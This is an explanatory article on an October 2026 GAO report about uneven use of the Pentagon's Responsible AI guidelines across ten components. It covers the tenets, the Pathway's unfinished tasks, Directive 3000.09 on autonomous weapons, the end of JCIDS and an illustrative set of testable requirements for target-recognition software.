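# Uneven use of Responsible AI guidelines across Pentagon components, as reported by GAO in October 2026

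## The GAO report and how it was made

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, reported on how the Department of Defense applies its guidelines for artificial intelligence. GAO had surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four officials said the requirements for their project did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials in four parts of the department also described difficulties from a period when the council that coordinates the work was not meeting. Officials told GAO that better access to expertise and knowledgeable staff would help.

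DOD calls its approach Responsible AI. GAO's October report, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as a way to make AI systems safe and trustworthy that should also speed their adoption. The guidelines consist of ethical principles from 2020, six "tenets" from a 2021 memorandum, and the 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway (the Pathway), which turns the tenets into 64 tasks.

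### What GAO can and cannot compel

GAO is part of Congress rather than the executive branch. *31 USC 716* requires each agency to give GAO's head, the Comptroller General, information about its duties, activities, organization and finances, and allows GAO to inspect agency records. If an agency does not produce a record in a reasonable time, the Comptroller General can write to the agency's head, who has 20 days to respond. In 2017 Congress spelled out that GAO may go to court for the records it needs. GAO's access has exceptions. Some statutes shield particular records, and the president or the White House budget director may certify that releasing certain kinds of record could substantially impair the operations of the government.

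Getting officials to talk is harder than getting access to files. In a September 2025 report on AI oversight across the government, GAO said that officials at the White House budget and science policy offices had declined to meet its auditors, though the science office sent written comments. The Responsible AI study relied heavily on what officials were willing to write down and explain, so their cooperation probably mattered more than the right to inspect files.

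GAO can recommend changes to an agency but cannot order them. Agencies must report to Congress and GAO on what they have done about the recommendations, and Congress can make a recommendation binding by passing a law. In October, GAO made two recommendations to DOD and suggested that Congress consider directing the department to carry out older ones on similar problems.

DOD "concurred" with both new recommendations, which means it told GAO that it agreed with them. Concurring does not commit anyone to a date or a budget. Under its protocols, GAO prefers written comments from agencies; DOD commented by email, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). A recommendation then stays "open" until GAO closes it as implemented or not implemented, according to an older page of GAO's *Reports & Testimonies*. In the standard entry for an open recommendation, shown on its *Government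 Operations* page, GAO promises an update once it has confirmed what the agency did.

A GAO representative told NPR that DOD had implemented neither recommendation by 22 October. That was only eight days after publication, so DOD's response to earlier GAO reports is more informative. DOD concurred with all seven recommendations in a 2022 report on its AI strategies, and GAO closed one of them as implemented only after DOD issued a new strategy in 2023. DOD does not always agree with GAO, and it disputed parts of a December 2023 report on its AI workforce, according to the trade publication DefenseScoop. Its concurrence in 2026 therefore indicates that it is not contesting the remedies GAO proposed, but does not show whether it will carry them out.

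### How DOD divides the work

A component is a major part of DOD: a military service such as the Army, a defense agency, a combatant command, or the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers. Components differ greatly in size and in how they want to use AI.

The Pathway splits Responsible AI work between a central office and these components. The central office is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO, an abbreviation for both the officer and the office), which issues guidance and policy. According to CDAO's *Responsible AI* page, the office creates policy, tools and training for the components. Each component carries out specific tasks from the Pathway and has to identify the people, expertise and money for them. CDAO officials told GAO that one of the first tasks the components finished was designating or hiring someone to lead Responsible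 AI in each component.

According to HSToday, another trade publication, the thinking behind this was that an organization should be able to fit Responsible AI into its existing workflows and structures, so that the guidelines do not become a barrier to using AI. Some unevenness follows from that choice. If the Army and Cyber Command each adapt the same guidance to their own procedures, their oversight bodies and paperwork will look different even where both take the guidance seriously. Because of this flexibility, CDAO's files alone could not have shown GAO how the guidelines work in practice, so the auditors had to ask the components.

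Three units within CDAO share the central work. The Responsible AI Division is charged with building trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring, and with removing policy obstacles. A Policy Branch writes or adjusts AI policy and runs "sandboxes" in which several agencies compare AI use cases with existing DOD policy to find gaps and safety problems. A Capabilities and Development Branch plans to gather lessons from across the department and share them. These descriptions come from CDAO officials, and those of the last two units are partly statements of intent.

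DOD has also reorganized the center more than once. CDAO succeeded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which DOD dissolved in 2022. CDAO at first reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking official, but in August 2025 DOD moved it under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. On 13 November 2026, a month after GAO published its report, the department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026).

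The new name does not alter the guidelines. As Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, explained, it follows a September executive order that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", and the order leaves existing AI regulations as they were. One side effect does bear on accountability. The office's redesigned website lists only its chief and his principal deputy, where earlier versions named other officials too. GAO's findings and recommendations all refer to CDAO, so the older name remains the practical one for discussing them. (DOD has a second name as well, the Department of War, which it has used since September 2025.)

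### The mandate and the survey

The study began with a request from the Senate Armed Services Committee. In July 2024 the committee sent the full Senate its version of the annual defense policy bill, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), with an explanatory document, Senate Report 118-188. That document asked GAO to review, among other things, how DOD implements and oversees its Responsible AI guidance. The request predates the second Trump administration and its push for faster military AI, but GAO reported its findings during that push.

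GAO's audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026. The 24-page report is dated 14 October 2026 and written in question-and-answer form. Its best-known numbers come from a survey. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that the survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025. GAO also used statements from CDAO officials and CDAO records, some as recent as April 2026.

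Ten components took part:

- the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps
- the Defense Intelligence Agency
- the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery
- the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction
- Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, two of the combatant commands

Each answered about a single "use case", GAO's term for a specific scenario in which someone employs AI. GAO's example is Maven, a DOD project dating from 2017 that detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. A use case can be as large as Maven, which has grown into what Vincent calls the Pentagon's flagship AI platform for command and control, but a narrow tool in a single office could also count as one.

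Among the ten projects, GAO mentions automatic target recognition (software that picks out likely targets in sensor data) and agentic AI (systems that carry out a series of steps toward a goal with limited human direction). NPR adds surveillance processing and support for tactical decisions. Chiara Eisner, who wrote the NPR story, says in its photo caption that three of the projects included weapons for counter-camouflage and target recognition. Counter-camouflage, judging by the name, means detecting things an adversary has hidden.

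Only some of the ten projects are weapons, but errors in other systems, such as one that sorts surveillance footage, can still affect a commander's decisions. The mix resembles DOD's known priorities. In a December 2023 report quoted by DefenseScoop, GAO described the department's warfighting AI as largely focused on recognizing targets, recommending actions to operators on the battlefield, and making uncrewed systems more autonomous. The first two appear among the ten projects.

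### How far ten answers reach

CDAO officials told GAO that DOD had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026, so GAO's sample of ten projects was less than 3 percent of the total. The officials thought the count was probably too low because, according to EconoTimes, they had worked from the data available and were still looking for more.

DOD is exempt from the requirement that other federal agencies compile inventories of their AI use cases, as GAO noted in a July 2025 report on generative AI. Eleven of those agencies listed a total of 1,110 use cases for 2024. Because they counted under a common requirement and DOD did not, DOD's figure of 378 is best read as a minimum, and the two totals do not show that DOD uses less AI.

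GAO calls its survey nongeneralizable, meaning that nobody can project the results onto the rest of the department. Even if GAO had drawn ten projects at random from the whole department and four officials had given a particular answer, the true share across DOD could lie anywhere from about 12 to about 74 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. GAO worked with selected components instead of a random draw, so not even that wide range applies. Four matching answers would support a claim about at least four Pentagon AI projects, but not about four in ten of them, and only if the officials described their projects correctly.

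That proviso matters because the answers are officials' own accounts. An official might present a project in a good light to a congressional auditor. The answers can also make a project look worse than it is, because someone who answers for a large program may not know what its engineers or contractors have planned. In that case, "don't know" mainly reflects the respondent's knowledge, not the state of the system. It is still useful to know what responsible officials believed about their projects, since an official who is unaware of a safeguard can't easily insist on it. But GAO's survey results are better evidence of those beliefs than of how the systems behave.

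Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were also at an early stage. A team that has only begun to build a system may not yet have written the requirements or the monitoring plan that GAO asked about. A count of yes and no answers does not show whether a team without these documents in the summer of 2025 had ignored the guidelines or had not yet reached that stage.

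The survey's timing is another limitation. In January 2026, five months after the survey closed, the Secretary of Defense issued a new AI strategy that called for an "AI first" fighting force. The strategy also stated that Responsible AI is to use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and it directed CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line. GAO's summaries of the ten projects are current through March 2026, but the survey answers describe how officials saw their projects under the earlier policy. They cannot show whether the new strategy has since made officials more or less attentive to the guidelines. Nearly all the answers also date from a pause in the coordinating council's meetings between late 2024 and August 2025, when officials may have had less help with the guidelines than they had before or after.

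Officials from four components described to GAO Responsible AI problems that arose while the council was not meeting and that collaboration would have eased. Bot Mutiny names two of the four, the Air Force and the Joint Staff, and the Joint Staff was not among the ten components in the survey. GAO therefore heard from at least eleven components, and it would be wrong to say that four of the ten had trouble during the pause.

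Four survey respondents said that their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and four said that their offices had not identified operational risks. Neither count identifies the components that missed the council, although the matching numbers make it easier to assume so.

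## What the Responsible AI guidelines say and how binding they are

The Responsible AI tenets are six sentences in a May 2021 memorandum. Four officials told GAO that their projects' requirements did not align with them. The tenets are more specific than DOD's five ethical principles and less specific than the 64 tasks of the Pathway. DOD did not write the principles, the tenets or the Pathway as a test that a project must pass before it can go ahead. A separate directive on autonomous weapons does contain such a test and makes the principles and the Pathway binding for weapons, so what a project team must do depends partly on whether its software belongs to a weapon.

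### The five principles

DOD adopted its ethical principles for AI on 21 February 2020. *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (Department of Defense, 2021), the memorandum that introduced the tenets, restated those principles. They apply to all of the department's AI, whatever its scale, from software that checks invoices to software that steers a drone.

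- Responsible: DOD personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and they remain responsible for how the department develops, deploys and uses AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in its AI.
- Traceable: the relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how to operate it. Methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation are open to audit.
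- Reliable: each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and DOD tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as the capability exists.
- Governable: engineers design AI to do its intended job and to detect and avoid unintended consequences. People can disengage or switch off a deployed system that behaves in ways they did not intend.

Testing a system against these principles is harder than agreeing with them. Checking whether an operator used an "appropriate" level of care requires first deciding what is appropriate. The equitable principle calls for steps against bias rather than an unbiased result, so a team could follow it and still end up with a biased system. The reliable principle comes closest to something an engineer could verify, because it is possible to check whether a team has written down what its system is for, but it sets no pass mark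 for the tests. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, judged the principles insufficient for putting Responsible AI into practice from development through acquisition to operations, and listed standard language and definitions among the basic tasks still to do.

### The six tenets

The principles mostly describe AI systems and the people who use them, and the tenets describe what the department has to build or change to get such systems.

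- Governance: DOD sets up structures and processes for oversight and accountability, both in each component and for the whole department, and states its guidelines, policies and incentives clearly.
- Warfighter trust: DOD educates and trains the people who will use AI. It also sets up a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence in its own output, and feedback from users.
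- AI product and acquisition lifecycle: DOD develops tools, policies and guidance so that its staff apply Responsible AI consistently while they acquire an AI product, using the methods of systems engineering and risk management.
- Requirements validation: DOD writes Responsible AI into all applicable requirements for AI, including the joint ones that a panel of senior officers, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, approves.
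- Responsible AI ecosystem: DOD works with other agencies, universities, industry and allies, and promotes global norms based on shared values.
- AI workforce: DOD builds, trains, equips and keeps a workforce that is ready for Responsible AI.

A team building target-recognition software can write Responsible AI into its requirements and can plan for monitoring, but it can do very little about global norms or the department's recruitment. Asking whether one project "aligns with the tenets" therefore makes good sense for only some of the six.

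The requirements tenet, which matters most for the four officials' answers, is also open to interpretation. It covers "applicable" requirements and "appropriate" AI capabilities, but the memorandum does not specify who decides what is applicable or appropriate. An official who reported no alignment could have been describing a team that ignored the tenet or one that had judged it inapplicable.

The tenets also do not correspond one to one with the principles. For example, the equitable principle is entirely about minimizing bias, but none of the six tenets mentions bias.

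### The Pathway, and one principle followed down

In the memorandum, the Deputy Secretary ordered a Pathway of practical actions with timelines and, where they made sense, metrics. The final version was due within 150 days, which would have been late October 2021. CDAO issued it in June 2022, about eight months after that, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General (2024), in an evaluation of how CDAO develops AI strategy and policy. (The Inspector General is the department's internal watchdog and is separate from GAO.)

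DOD grouped the Pathway's 64 tasks, which it calls lines of effort, by tenet and assigned an office or component to each. According to GAO, one aim of the tasks was to develop the tools, processes and resources needed to build the principles into every stage of an AI system's life.

Under the "traceable" principle, for example, staff should understand how an AI system was developed, and its data and methods should be auditable. To put this into practice, the lifecycle tenet requires the department to supply tools and guidance to people acquiring AI. One product of the Pathway was the Responsible AI Toolkit, a process CDAO developed for assessing, tracking and improving how well a project follows the principles.

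A team building software to classify satellite images could work through the toolkit and decide to record where its training images came from, who labeled them, and which version of the data produced each version of the model. If the software later mistook fuel trucks for missile launchers, an investigator could use those records to check whether the training images included fuel trucks seen from a similar angle. Without the records, the investigator may only be able to confirm the error.

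Each step in this chain happens only if someone chooses to take it. The Department of Defense Inspector General noted that CDAO itself describes the toolkit as voluntary. Some teams could not take the last step even if they wanted to. A Marine Corps response to GAO's survey said that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, Bot Mutiny reports, and an Air Force response said that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or model characteristics. A team that buys such a model can't document its training data unless the contract gives the team access to that data.

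### What 29 unfinished tasks can tell

CDAO's records listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort as unfinished in April 2026, according to EconoTimes and Bot Mutiny, citing GAO. That leaves 35 finished, about 55 percent, almost four years after CDAO issued the Pathway.

The count is decent evidence that DOD has not yet built everything it decided it needed. Some teams in GAO's survey may have been working without a tool or guidance that DOD had promised them in the Pathway.

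The count is a poor measure of how AI projects are doing, though. The tasks belong to offices and components, not to AI systems, so the count can't be used to conclude that 45 percent of projects fall short, or that any particular project does. It also gives every task equal weight, although naming a Responsible AI lead in each component was surely less work than developing new ways to test AI. And it doesn't measure how much of an unfinished task remains, or how many people use any tool that a finished task produced.

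The 29 tasks could partly explain why four officials reported requirements that did not align with the tenets, but that depends on which tasks they are. They would be relevant if many fall under requirements validation, and would have little to do with those answers if most concern cooperation with allies.

### Memorandums, instructions and directives

DOD's formal policy documents differ in rank. A directive, approved by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense, sets policy, delegates authority and assigns responsibilities. An instruction usually applies policy to a particular field and often includes procedures, and the head of the office in charge of that field can issue it. Both normally stay in force until DOD replaces or cancels them. A memorandum is closer to an official letter, though it can contain orders. DOD uses a special kind, the directive-type memorandum, for policy that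 cannot wait for the full process. An ordinary memorandum does not have the same established standing among the department's rules as a directive or instruction.

All of these are internal policy, so departing from one will normally lead to a correction by superiors, an audit finding or a refused approval rather than a court case. They differ in how easily someone can notice a departure and stop it. A directive may prevent a program from proceeding until named officials have signed. An instruction often lets an auditor check a project's paperwork against a list of required steps. A memorandum depends more on whether the official who signed it keeps asking about it. An official who defies a direct order in a memorandum could still face discipline, but a project may go from design to deployment without anyone checking it against the memorandum.

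Alissa Czyz of GAO told Eisner that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction, but that the department has "signaled" that they should be implemented. She also said that people who build AI at the Pentagon understood the tenets to be important even though they were not rules.

Czyz is right about the rank of the Department of Defense memorandum but perhaps a little too gentle about its wording. The sentence that introduces the tenets states that the department "will" implement Responsible AI in accordance with them, which is the language of an order. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary, issued the memorandum, and she also approved the binding directive on autonomous weapons in 2023. The tenets therefore have authority, but the memorandum gives no order to anyone running a project. Its dated orders are to name members of the coordinating council within 14 days, train them,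 and deliver the Pathway and a set of reports.

A newer memorandum can also override an older one. CDAO has to align existing policy with the January 2026 AI strategy, which is itself a memorandum from the Secretary. Where the strategy and the 2021 tenets conflict, an official would probably follow the strategy. However, the strategy did not cancel the older guidance. GAO still treats the Pathway as one of the documents that assign responsibilities for Responsible AI as of January 2026.

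### The overdue AI policy

DOD has had trouble turning its AI memorandums into formal policy. In February 2022 the Deputy Secretary ordered CDAO and the department's administration office to issue a directive chartering CDAO by 1 June 2022. In June 2024, two years after the deadline, the charter was still a draft, as was the instruction meant to implement it, which was to cover the department's data, analytics and AI activities. The Department of Defense Inspector General reported both delays in November 2024. Officials blamed how much coordination the charter needed across DOD and a shortage of staff in the administration office to publish policy.

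In the meantime, responsibilities were unclear. CDAO and the department's Chief Information Officer disagreed about what counted as "digital infrastructure", and officials on both sides worried that their responsibilities overlapped. The Inspector General also found more than 60 authoritative documents whose listed owner was still one of the four organizations merged into CDAO in 2022. The draft directive and instruction would have canceled or absorbed six of these documents.

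CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed with the Inspector General's recommendations. It conceded that DOD might not be getting the full benefits of AI, but suggested a different reason, that components might not be implementing AI capabilities uniformly because the department works in silos. The Inspector General declined to adopt that wording for lack of evidence. CDAO was referring to AI in general, not the Responsible AI guidelines, but its explanation is consistent with the uneven use of the guidelines that GAO later found among ten components.

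DOD has since finished some of the overdue work. CDAO had completed a separate plan for carrying out DOD's 2023 AI strategy by the time the Inspector General published, and the Inspector General closed that recommendation. DOD has evidently issued the charter too, because GAO cites a chartering directive with the same title as the draft. The directive gives CDAO primary responsibility for overseeing policy on developing and deploying AI.

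It is less clear what happened to the instruction. CDAO told the Inspector General in September 2024 that it was in the process of issuing the instruction and that the document would define key AI terms, which is close to what CSET thought the department needed. Such an instruction would be a natural place for DOD to turn the tenets into steps that project teams must follow, if it chose to do so. A charter establishes who oversees AI policy but does not by itself give project managers new duties.

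### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

DOD has a binding policy for one class of AI. Its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 directive of the same name. The 2023 version covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find, track and point out possible targets.

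The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapons, which excludes much military AI.

Every weapon it does cover must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Each must also go through rigorous testing under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Most autonomous weapons also need senior review twice. Before formal development, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before it goes into service, it needs approval again from the same officials, except that the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research official. If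 later changes to the algorithms, mission or targets take the weapon outside what the officials approved, it must go through both reviews again.

The Department of Defense exempts several kinds of weapon from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- autonomous weapons that operators supervise and that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, so long as they target objects and not people
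- supervised autonomous weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels in the same limited way
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as some kinds of jamming

A weapon exempt from the senior review still goes through the ordinary approvals for buying weapons. Staff are also supposed to document why it is exempt, before development and again before fielding.

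Under the directive, AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "will be consistent with" the ethical principles and the Pathway, so they are mandatory for weapons, not just advice. The Department of Defense repeats this requirement in its own summary of the directive. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) described the principles as binding on new weapons programs, but also noted that the directive does not forbid developing or deploying autonomous weapons.

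The Pathway is largely a list of tasks for offices, so it is not obvious what would make a weapon consistent with it. Apparently to address this problem, the directive tells CDAO and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the principles and the Pathway. It also makes CDAO responsible for guidance on how to demonstrate that an AI system adheres to them. Without such requirements, two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the same weapon complies.

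Outsiders also can see little of how strictly DOD applies the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that identified no weapon that had gone through the senior review under the 2012 version. Asked about this in January 2023, a DOD official said he could not comment on individual systems. Few weapons may have met the definition, or DOD may have kept its reviews confidential.

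The directive appears to still be in force in late 2026, though the evidence is indirect. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the department's definitions, which suggests that DOD had not yet replaced them. He also described disagreement over the meaning of "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap. The disagreement matters in practice because the definition determines which weapons go to the three senior officials. The January strategy makes a revision more likely, but its general order to align AI policy does not cancel the directive.

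### What would count as a violation

Two invented cases help to show when a departure from the guidelines breaks a rule.

In one example, an Army team builds software that highlights likely targets on a gunner's screen, and the gunner chooses a target and fires. The weapon is semi-autonomous, so it does not need the senior review. The team never wrote Responsible AI into the software's requirements. This departs from the requirements tenet of the 2021 memorandum, but no approval depends on following that tenet.

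However, the directive still applies to the gunner's weapon, which must therefore be consistent with the principles and the Pathway. The team might not have breached the directive by leaving Responsible AI out of its requirements if it still defined the software's uses, tested it properly and kept good records. If it did none of those things, it broke a binding policy, even though the three senior officials will never review the weapon.

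The result also depends on which tenet the team neglected. The directive itself requires provisions for monitoring, so that staff notice when a change in a weapon's design or surroundings calls for new tests. A team that made no such provisions would violate the directive as well as neglect the tenet on warfighter trust.

If the Army puts the same software on an unarmed surveillance drone to highlight objects for an analyst, Directive 3000.09 no longer applies, and the principles apply only through the memorandums. The team then has fewer binding duties, even though the code and its errors may be identical and an analyst's mistake could still lead to a strike on the wrong building. This seems the hardest part of these cases to defend as policy, since software that informs a decision to attack can matter as much as software inside the weapon.

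The other case is a munition that circles over an area and picks its own targets. All the required officials approve it before development and again before fielding, but the file doesn't mention the tenets. That omission is not in itself a violation, because the directive refers to the principles and the Pathway but does not name the tenets. DOD organized the Pathway around the tenets, so one could argue that they apply indirectly, although several concern matters such as recruitment and alliances, which reviewers could not sensibly apply to a munition.

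Approving the munition without considering the principles or the Pathway at all would be more serious, because the officials would have signed without establishing something the directive requires. The program could still proceed on their signatures, but an auditor could fairly report that the review was incomplete.

"Violation" is therefore too strong a word for what the four officials told GAO about their requirements. They described a departure from guidance that DOD had ordered itself to follow but had not made a condition of any project's approval. Some of the ten projects included weapons, and for those, a requirement that ignores the tenets might coincide with a breach of Directive 3000.09. Someone would have to compare the weapon's design, test results and records with the directive to find out, because asking about the tenets would not be enough.

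## Oversight bodies and written requirements in the ten projects

All ten components had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet to the project they described to GAO. EconoTimes reports that nine had established oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities. These are among the better results in the survey, but a component could achieve them before reviewing any AI system. The results for requirements, which relate more closely to what engineers and contractors build, are less favorable.

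### Bodies and activities

The governance tenet covers both oversight bodies and oversight activities. An oversight body is a group with a responsibility, such as a board that advises on AI. An oversight activity is something the group does, such as checking test results or investigating a user's complaint.

Suppose a command's guidance creates an AI board with a chair, a lawyer and a testing expert. The board exists once the commander signs the guidance, but without a procedure for sending it projects, a team could put new targeting software into service without the board hearing about it. A board that gets a yearly briefing might notice a problem, perhaps months late. It can stop a project only if the team needs its approval for something, such as funding for the next phase or use of the software in the field.

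GAO's totals do not separate these cases, and both totals include components that had only made a start. Bot Mutiny applies the phrase "in guidance" to the activities as well as the bodies, which would mean that some of the seven had guidance calling for reviews but had not yet held any. The totals do show that at least two components had a body, or the beginnings of one, but had taken no steps to set up oversight activities.

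An oversight board can be consistent with the guidelines without having the power to stop a project. In the Pathway, the Department of Defense (2022) told CDAO to explore "whether a review procedure is needed" to keep warfighting systems consistent with the ethical principles, and to estimate how much such a review might delay them. Other governance tasks were to staff oversight bodies with suitable experts, give users and developers a way to report concerns, and report good practices and failures to CDAO at least once a year. Apart from a task on the existing senior review of autonomous weapons, none of the governance tasks involves the power to stop a project.

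### Two versions of the finding on requirements

Published accounts differ on what four of the ten officials denied about their project's requirements. Eisner writes that the requirements were not "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", quoting only those five words. EconoTimes reports that the four officials said *no* requirements for their project matched the tenets.

The difference would matter for a project with 40 requirements, two of which reflect the tenets. An official might well say no when asked whether "the requirements" align, but would have to say yes when asked whether any of them do. The EconoTimes version, which uses the "any" wording, seems more likely to reflect GAO's question because it is much easier to answer with a yes or no. It also makes the finding starker, because four projects would then have had no requirements that the official connected with the tenets.

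Under that version, one aligned requirement would have been enough for each of the other six projects. Some of the six officials may also have answered that they did not know.

Having an oversight body evidently did not guarantee aligned requirements. Nine of the ten components had a body or had started to form one, so at least three of the four projects without aligned requirements belonged to those components.

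### What a requirement does

A requirement is a written statement of what a system must do or how well it must perform. For example, "Detect armored vehicles in drone video" is a requirement, but a poor one because it doesn't specify how many vehicles the software may miss.

Inside Government Contracts' *JCIDS Rewired* (2025) describes the requirements process as the first step in US defense acquisition, when officials define the problem and decide what the department should buy or build. The requirements then shape the contract. As GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) explains, an agency can use a fixed-price contract when its requirements are reasonably definite. When they are too vague to estimate costs accurately, it may have to reimburse the contractor's costs instead. Testers later use the requirements to judge whether the product is good enough. If the requirements omit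 something, a contractor can usually leave it out and still deliver what the government ordered.

DOD first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted the new capabilities as quickly as possible. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told GAO that, without them, they could not hold vendors accountable for their weekly deliverables. They have since been adding metrics and requirements for the models' performance before awarding follow-on contracts. Maven still became a flagship project, so a lack of early requirements need not ruin a project, but its managers concluded that they needed them.

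The Federal Emergency Management Agency, a civilian agency, had a similar problem. To meet its deadlines, it bought an AI planning tool through an existing contract that did not allow it to require the vendor to test the tool after the award. Agreeing with the tenets would make little difference to a military team in the same position, because its contract would give it no way to require the test.

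### The August 2025 reform

Until 2025, many military requirements went through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). The services wrote long justifications for new programs, and the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, made up of the services' second-ranking officers, validated them. On 20 August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the department to abolish JCIDS, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* notes that the order gave the job of setting requirements back to the services after 22 years.

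GAO's survey had closed six days earlier, so the reform cannot explain the four officials' answers, but it does affect how DOD could respond to them.

Under the Pathway's requirements tenet, the Joint Staff was to draft a council memorandum on how the requirements process should change to accommodate Responsible AI. The council now has a much smaller part in that process. Under the Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), the published version of the order, a document counts as a joint requirement only if the council's chair signs a memorandum giving a legal basis and a justification for it. Otherwise the service that sponsors the project validates its own requirements. The order does not specify who validates requirements for a defense agency, and three of the ten surveyed components were defense agencies.

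The tenet still applies, because the Department of Defense did not limit it to joint requirements, but each service now has more freedom in how to apply it. The services must also find and remove low-value reviews, documents and certifications, and nobody carrying out the reform may add a review layer that could delay new technology. An official who wants a Responsible AI check in the Army's requirements process would have to show that it is worth the time.

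How much DOD has lost depends on how useful the joint council was. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary, told Breaking Defense that the system produced a lot of bureaucracy and very little value, and that its members "never met a military service requirement they didn't like". An anonymous senior service official called the council's review an important gate for rigor. The official mainly worried that the services would buy equipment that doesn't work well for the joint force, which is a different problem from unsafe AI. The council was still validating requirements when four officials told GAO that theirs did not align with the tenets. This suggests the council was a weak safeguard for Responsible AI, although some of the ten projects may have been too small to come before it.

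### An illustration: target recognition

The example below is hypothetical, and its numbers do not come from any DOD program. An Army team wants software that marks armored vehicles in drone video for an analyst. The requirements tenet does not specify what the software's requirements should contain, so the team turns to the ethical principles. For each principle, the team works out how the software could fail to meet it, then writes a limit that a tester can check.

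| Principle | Illustrative requirement | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable (performance) | The software marks at least 90 percent of armored vehicles and wrongly marks at most 1 percent of civilian ones. | Government testers run it on labeled video that the vendor has never seen. |
| Reliable (defined uses) | The limits hold in daylight, over desert and farmland, from 1,000 to 3,000 meters. In other conditions the software displays a warning. | Testers feed it footage of snow and darkness and check that the warning appears. |
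| Traceable | For each version of the model, the vendor supplies a record of where every training image came from and who labeled it. | An auditor picks 50 images at random and traces each to its source. |
| Governable | An operator can switch off the marking within two seconds without losing the video. | Trained operators try this during a simulated mission, and every attempt must work. |

The error limit determines how much testing the team needs. If the software wrongly marked 1 percent of civilian vehicles, its chance of making no mistakes on *n* of them would be 0.99 to the power of *n*, which falls below 5 percent at 299 vehicles. Testers who see no mistakes in 299 vehicles can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is under 1 percent. If they see one mistake, they need 473 vehicles in total for the same confidence. The vehicles also have to be separate cases, so 299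 frames of the same truck would not be enough.

A limit on false alarms can look strict and still be too loose. If a road carries 10,000 vehicles, ten of them armored, software that only just meets both limits would mark nine of the armored vehicles and about 100 civilian ones, so more than nine in ten of its marks would be wrong. The team would need a tighter limit on false alarms, or an additional requirement for what share of the marks must be right in realistic traffic.

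The conditions of use matter because image-recognition models often do worse on scenes unlike those in their training data. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency found that a model for assessing disaster damage did poorly at distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions missing from its training images. A vehicle detector trained on one country's roads could likewise be less accurate on another's.

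The four requirements would have little effect unless the contract supported them. In the Pathway, the Department of Defense planned standard contract clauses on independent government testing, performance monitoring and data rights, along with a remedy when a vendor's product cannot be used in line with the ethical principles. It also planned a repository of AI requirements for common uses, so that teams would not have to write each one from scratch. Target recognition would be an obvious candidate for the repository.

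Some of the guidelines, such as the call for appropriate judgment, are hard to turn into testable requirements. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist. The team could require training for the analysts and check that they completed it, but this would not prove that they exercise good judgment.

### From "no aligned requirement" to "guidelines not followed"

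None of the requirements in the table mentions the tenets. An official on that project who searched its documents for "Responsible AI" would find nothing, and could honestly tell GAO that no requirements were aligned. The software would still have an error limit, defined uses, traceable data and an off switch. Good engineers wanted most of these features long before DOD adopted its principles, so some of the four projects may well have been in this position.

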